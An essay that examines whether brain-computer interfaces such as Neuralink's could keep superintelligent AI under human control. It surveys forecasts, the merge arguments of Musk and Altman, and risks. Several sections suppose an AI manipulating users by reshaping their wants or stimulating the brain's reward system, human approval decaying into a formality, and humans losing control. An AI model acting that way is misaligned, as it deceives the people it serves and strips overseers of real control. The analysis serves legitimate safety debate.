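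One of Neuralink's co-founders has produced a rival device with 4,096 electrodes, four times as many as the N1, according to PC Gamer's *A new brain-computer interface from the co-founder of Neuralink*. If more electrodes were enough to let people communicate faster, users of devices like these should soon do so.

### The 2017 forecast

In April 2017 Musk predicted that healthy people could be getting brain implants as computer interfaces within eight to ten years, or between spring 2025 and spring 2027. Regalado called Musk's timelines "pure malarkey". He argued that a brain implant is a medical device that requires neurosurgery, and that each stage of testing takes years. NeuroPace, for example, took 16 years, from 1997 to 2013, to develop and win approval for an implant that stops epileptic seizures, and epilepsy is a serious illness for which brain surgery is already common. An implant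 for healthy people would need extraordinary evidence of safety. Regalado knew of only one healthy person who had received a brain implant, a scientist who experimented on himself in Central America and suffered life-threatening complications.

As of December 2026, the forecast has a few months left to run and will almost certainly fail. Neuralink's trials are for people with serious medical conditions. In November, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company to begin LINK, a trial for people with ALS. It is Neuralink's first pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman (2026) points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental. If Neuralink moved at the same speed as NeuroPace, it would win its first approval in 2032, for patients. It may well be quicker,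 but healthy customers would still have to come later.

Musk's shorter-term forecasts have slipped too. According to Fortune, he hoped in December 2021 that the first human implants would take place in 2022 if the FDA agreed. Arbaugh received his implant just over a year after the end of 2022.

But Regalado was too pessimistic about the engineering. He wrote that technology for safely recording from more than a hundred neurons at once was mostly at the blueprint stage, but within seven years a person was living at home with a 1,024-electrode brain implant. He also thought that producing accurate text at the speed of talking might be possible with some big advances, and speech implants are now perhaps halfway to that goal.

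### Implants and AI since 2017

Musk wanted the interface to arrive before superintelligence, or at least not long after it, so the pace of AI matters as much as the pace of Neuralink. When he spoke at Asilomar, the most famous recent achievement in AI was a program that had beaten a champion at Go. No agent could yet take a one-sentence instruction and carry out a varied task on an ordinary computer. By the time Neuralink connected a person to such an agent, agents were doing a day's worth of skilled programming on their own. In 2022 Fortune's reporter judged that many computer scientists thought superintelligence was at least a few decades away, and that a high-bandwidth link between minds and computers was "years, if not decades" off. The estimate for superintelligence now looks much less accurate than the estimate for the link.

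Ten years after its founding, Neuralink had a little over 30 participants. Each implant requires an operation, and researchers then have to wait to see whether the threads stay in place and the patient stays well. AI developers, by contrast, release several new models a year and can give each one to all their users the same day.

The N1 also works in only one direction, from the brain to the computer. Musk's plan requires the AI to send information back to the brain, but users of the present implant get the computer's responses through a screen or speaker. The chip Neuralink described in 2021 could stimulate neurons as well as record them, and the company is developing an implant called Blindsight to give some vision to blind people. Even if Blindsight succeeds, it would send the brain simple images, which is far from sending it ideas.

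Superintelligence had not arrived by December 2026, so brain interfaces could still come first, as Musk proposed. AI may also speed up the development of implants, as it already has by improving the decoders, and participants can receive better software without another operation. Safety testing is harder to speed up, because a trial that follows participants for 12 months after surgery takes at least 12 months.

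## Whether an AI joined to the brain would be under human control

Suppose engineers build everything Musk asked for, a safe implant that is fast in both directions and that the brain can keep up with. His argument still depends on the AI doing what its owner wants. Musk expects it to because he thinks the AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, and those two parts of the brain seem to work together.

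### Why the cortex serves the limbic system

Musk developed the analogy in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system, yet is "largely in service to the limbic system". His main example was sex: the limbic system creates the desire for it, the cortex puts enormous effort into getting it, and phones now help through dating apps. He suggested that a friendly superintelligence might likewise try to make the human limbic system happy.

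The example does show that a more intelligent system can work for a less intelligent one. But at Asilomar Musk attributed the partnership's success to good bandwidth, and other explanations seem better. The cortex and the limbic system grow from the same genes and share a body, so both die if it starves, and the cortex cannot leave or copy itself elsewhere. Older parts of the brain also supply many of the rewards from which the cortex learns, so it never had wholly separate goals. Even with a faster connection, a company would still train an AI on other data, towards targets the company chose, and run it on computers that would keep working after the user's death.

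Musk's picture of the brain is also out of date. *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen, 2020) argues that the parts of the brain changed together as it evolved, rather than new layers being added to an unchanged old brain. If so, the cortex and the limbic system are an even worse model for the relationship between a person and a machine that someone else built.

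The cortex also does not always act on the limbic system's drives. People diet, take vows of celibacy and go on hunger strike. They use contraception to satisfy the sex drive while preventing the reproduction it evolved to bring about. An AI that served people in the same way might give them the feeling of getting what they want without actually providing it, and a connection that can write to the brain would make this easy. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner gave rats a lever that sent current into their own brains. In Olds's later experiments, some rats pressed the lever thousands of times an hour. If an AI's goal were to keep the limbic system happy, electrical stimulation would be the most direct way to achieve it.

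### The case for a single team

Other supporters of the merge do not rely on the limbic system. Altman, in *The Merge* (2017), argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so people should want "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". In the alternative he imagined, humans would be a "biological bootloader", like the small program that starts a computer, and would then fade away. Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), expects tiny robots to link the cortex to remote computers during the 2030s. He regards AI as an extension of human beings, as earlier tools were, so he does not fear it as a rival species.

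But a team whose members all care about one another already includes an AI that cares about people, and Altman does not explain how joining the AI to a brain would make it care. Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, replied that Altman's version assumes that the machines will want to bring people with them. People are fairly safe without implants if the machines do want this, and an implant gives them no reason to want it if they don't.

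The merge would help most if an AI had no strong aims of its own and did whatever the person connected to it seemed to want. A close connection could then supply the AI's aims, which it might otherwise have to guess. Some AI systems may turn out like this, and for those systems Musk's worry about a separate AI that goes off "by itself" has some force. Developers would still have to know that they had built such a system, and not one that only behaved like it in tests.

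Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues more modestly that people will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world without new technologies besides AI, and that a faster fusion of people and machines is probably one of them. This argument for making people more capable may well be right, but it gives no reason to expect that the AI will be safe.

Altman has since co-founded a company, Merge Labs, to pursue the idea. It launched publicly in January 2026 with a first funding round of about $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the games entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). Gülen (2026), in *OpenAI secures largest stake in $250 million Merge Labs seed round*, reports that the company is valued at $850 million and is working on ultrasound to avoid brain surgery. Chowdhry (2026),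 in *Merge Labs*, reports that it wants devices that carry a lot of information, work with advanced AI and are eventually safe and accessible enough for broad use. Its mission is to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". OpenAI says in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it invested to give anyone a more natural way to interact with AI. These are reasons for wanting a better product, and they differ greatly from Altman's 2017 argument about two species in conflict.

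Sam Altman's public language has also softened. In 2025 he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", as TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* reports. In May 2026 he said that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people". The Nation (2026) contrasted this sharply with the essay.

### Influence in both directions

Altman's essay contains some of the best evidence against the merge. He argued that it had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He admitted that he found the algorithms very hard to resist, and that he had been addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to stop. The algorithms' makers had set their targets, and Altman's own wants changed to fit, even over the slow connection of screens and thumbs that Musk wants to replace.

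A faster connection would increase the AI's influence on the person as well as the person's influence on the AI. Someone who could read another person's thoughts would find it easier both to help and to defraud them. Musk said at Asilomar that the AI would be "tied to our will", but an AI could meet that condition by changing what people want.

A user might not notice the AI's influence. In Urban's description of the merge, people would experience the AI's solution as their own and say "I got it". This would remove a safeguard, though Urban meant it as an attraction. Someone who reads a chatbot's advice on a screen can stop and ask who is giving it and why, which would be much harder if the advice felt like their own hunch.

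Developers would need to get the AI's goals right before connecting it to anyone. This is the alignment problem, which the merge was supposed to help with, and anyone who had already solved it would need the merge much less. Stuart Russell, who sat on the Asilomar panel, remarked in *Human Compatible* (2019) that if people need brain surgery merely to survive their own technology, they have perhaps made a mistake somewhere along the line. Musk would answer that nobody can stop the technology, so people must take the best remedy left. That would be a good answer if the surgery worked. Russell's preferred remedy, which involves no surgery, is to design machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them.

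### Learning human values from the brain

A better safety argument for connecting brains to AI is that it might help AI learn what people want. An AI might fail people because it doesn't know this, even if it has no aims that conflict with theirs. Companies now train AI partly on people's ratings of its answers, but a rating captures little of the judgment behind it. Someone may approve an answer despite a doubt they never put into words, and a brain recording might pick up that doubt.

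In *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to Get More Data for AI Alignment* (2021), the philosopher Robert Long distinguished this use of brain interfaces from merging with AI and from making people more intelligent. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault and colleagues reviewed several related ideas, including training AI on brain recordings and working out which quantities the brain learns to optimise.

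The difficulty is deciding which brain signals reflect a person's values. A dieter's brain may respond strongly to a cake that the dieter has decided not to eat, and an AI that learned only from that response would get the dieter's values wrong. Training an AI to produce signs of approval in the brain would also reward it for triggering those signs whether or not the person approved. Researchers would need people's considered judgments as well, and people mostly give those in words, which limits how quickly researchers could collect them.

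Still, this is worth trying, and it needs far less than Musk's plan. A few hundred volunteers could provide recordings in a laboratory, and everyone else could use the resulting AI through a keyboard.

### Slow partners and unmerged machines

Competition would threaten a person's control even over a friendly AI. Musk told Fridman that for an AI communicating at terabits per second, talking to a person would be "like talking to a tree". Two companies might use the same AI, one requiring a merged owner to approve every important decision and the other letting the AI act at once. If the AI's judgment is better than the owner's, the first company gains nothing from the delay and loses business. Its owner would be under pressure to approve more decisions with less checking, until the approval was a formality.

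In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won a chess tournament against teams that included grandmasters, and for some years the best player in the world seemed to be a person working with a program. The programs then improved so much that a human partner now adds very little. Musk used Stockfish, the leading chess program, as his example in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). He said AI would reach "Stockfish level", where people have no way to compete, in writing software and then in everything else.

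The best reply is that people can set goals without being fast. Shareholders direct large companies with a few votes a year, and Musk's suggestion that people could be a "source of will" is similar. But shareholders can rely on courts, audits and the power to dismiss a chief executive, who also needs a salary. People would need similar power over a superintelligence, which bandwidth does not provide. Governments could require human approval for important decisions, but the rule would have to bind foreign competitors too.

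Every leading AI system in 2026 runs without a link to a human brain, and one dangerous system of this kind would be enough to cause the disaster Musk feared. Billions of people with AI partners could perhaps defend themselves, as Musk might argue, but their AIs would do most of the defending and could do it just as well for people without implants.

### Hacking and coercion

An implant would also give a hostile AI or person access to the brain. In 2017 the FDA announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States because attackers within radio range might have been able to change their settings. No one was known to have been harmed. A device that can write to the cortex would be a far more valuable target, and AI may be very good at finding its security flaws. The Economist's interviewer told Musk that the American government had stepped in over Mythos, a model from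 the AI company Anthropic, because of its cybersecurity risks. Musk replied that Amazon had spotted the risks and called the White House.

Engineers can reduce the danger by giving the implant a physical off switch or by building it to read from the brain but never write to it. The read-only design is safer, but it gives up half of what Musk wanted, because the AI's output would still reach the user through the eyes and ears.

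Coercion through a brain interface would not require hacking. An employer might demand data on how closely staff were paying attention, and police would have stronger reasons to want access. Colorado and California passed laws in 2024 that treat data from the nervous system as sensitive personal information. Such laws restrain companies much better than they restrain a government that wants the data for itself.

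Musk's own argument makes it harder to consent freely. If people without an interface became useless, as he warned, refusing one would mean giving up work and influence, which few people could do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) observes that advocates tend to present such changes as inevitable and universal. People who believe this have little reason to ask whether they want the operation.

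### Who would have the power

Musk expected the merge to make the world "more egalitarian than today" because everyone would have it. Phones are a fair precedent, since they began as luxuries and reached billions of people. Implants would spread more slowly if each one required an operation. A head start might matter a great deal if early users could use their new abilities to get further ahead. A device that worked by ultrasound would make wide access easier, if Merge Labs can build one.

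In Urban's account, the AI half of the merged mind runs on remote computers, so their owner could alter, ration or switch off part of everyone's thinking. OpenAI was meant to prevent this concentration of power, but Musk complained to The Economist that it had become an $800 billion company that keeps its technology closed. His interviewer pointed out that Musk holds about 80% of the votes in SpaceX, which now includes his own AI business. Musk answered that the founders of Google and Meta have similar control.

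Google no longer has the near-monopoly in AI that Musk feared when he helped to found OpenAI. Competition between companies ended it, without any brain implants. In 2026, Musk named Anthropic as the leader and said that a Chinese model was getting quite close.

Equal access to AI also carries a risk. Musk's comparison with Superman assumes that people from Krypton keep one another in check, which they would do if defence were about as easy as attack. But if one person in a billion could use an AI to make a weapon that the rest could not stop, giving everyone the same powers would make things worse. Musk now seems to accept part of this. In October 2026, according to Huxiu's Chinese digest of an interview, he said that if rival laboratories found that a new model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, its developer should delay the release and fix it. That is sensible, but it is not the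 same as giving AI power to anyone who wants it.

### Who would come out of the merge

The philosopher Susan Schneider raises a different worry in *Artificial You* (2019), that a person might not survive merging with AI. She imagines a shop that sells brain enhancements and asks whether a customer who bought them would still be the same person. On one popular view, a person is a pattern of memories and ways of thinking, and survives as long as the pattern does. Even on this view, which seems compatible with merging, a large enough enhancement would break the pattern. The view also has trouble with copies, because a computer could run the same pattern twice, and two beings cannot both be the one original person. Schneider adds that nobody knows whether microchips can support consciousness. Someone who replaced enough of their brain with microchips might die, even if the resulting being reported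 feeling fine.

She recommends humility about these questions. Her argument is strongest against replacing parts of the brain, whereas Musk proposes adding a layer and leaving the brain in place. People also change a great deal between the ages of five and fifty, and most would say they survive it.

Adding an AI layer to the brain still leaves Musk with a problem. An AI that stays loosely attached remains "other", which he thought was the danger. If the AI instead becomes part of the person and does nearly all of the thinking, then the person who is supposed to be in control is nearly all AI. That being would control itself, but this would not reassure anyone who wanted humans to stay in control.

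### Musk's position since 2017

In 2018 Musk made much the same case as he had at Asilomar. He told Axios that people must merge with machines to meet an "existential threat", and that Neuralink's long-term aim was a symbiosis with AI that would keep governments and large corporations from monopolising intelligence. He thought this would take about a decade. As a warning, he said that once humans became cleverer than other primates, they pushed those primates into small corners of the world and into zoos.

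By the 2024 Fridman interview, symbiosis was still Musk's long-term aim, but his argument had moved towards keeping people useful. He said that even in the most benign future, the AI would get bored waiting for people to speak.

In an interview The Economist published in July 2026, Musk said he expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. Asked whether people would still be in control in ten years, he said, "I think it is unlikely," and compared them to chimpanzees. (The title of a clip from the interview, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), presents this as a flat prediction.) When the interviewer reminded him of his old fear that people would become pet Labradors, he replied that Labradors are pretty happy. He thought it would be "an exercise in vanity" to imagine that he would control an AI vastly smarter than himself. He said people can try to give AI good values, and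 that the most important of these for safety are truth-seeking and curiosity. He also proposed that rival companies test each other's models for a week or two before release. He did not offer a brain interface as a way to keep control.

Musk made the same argument in October to his biographer, Walter Isaacson. Allen (2026), in *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*, focused on the public finances, but Huxiu's digest covers AI safety at length. According to the digest, Musk said that people will be unable to give orders to a system a thousand or a million times more capable than they are. He said it would probably leave them alone, as people leave chimpanzees alone in a nature reserve, and that a curious AI would find a living civilisation more interesting than an empty universe. In 2018 he had used chimpanzees as a warning. People have destroyed much of chimpanzees'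 habitat and experimented on them in laboratories despite being curious about them, so curiosity seems to be weak protection.

That month Musk also gave a more hopeful meaning to his long-standing warning that humanity might be only a "biological bootloader" for AI. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he said humanity might consider it a success to have spread superintelligence beyond Earth.

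Musk came closest to the 2017 argument in an interview with the magazine Tablet on 1 December 2026. In Huxiu's translation, he says that even if technology greatly raises human intelligence, people should remain as a last safety backstop for digital intelligence, because nobody yet knows how robust it is. He also mentions brain interfaces, but as a way to feed artificial sights and tastes to the senses. He does not withdraw the idea of a merge in any of these 2026 interviews, and Neuralink is still working on connecting people to AI. But when interviewers ask how to make superintelligence safe, he now talks about the values it should have.
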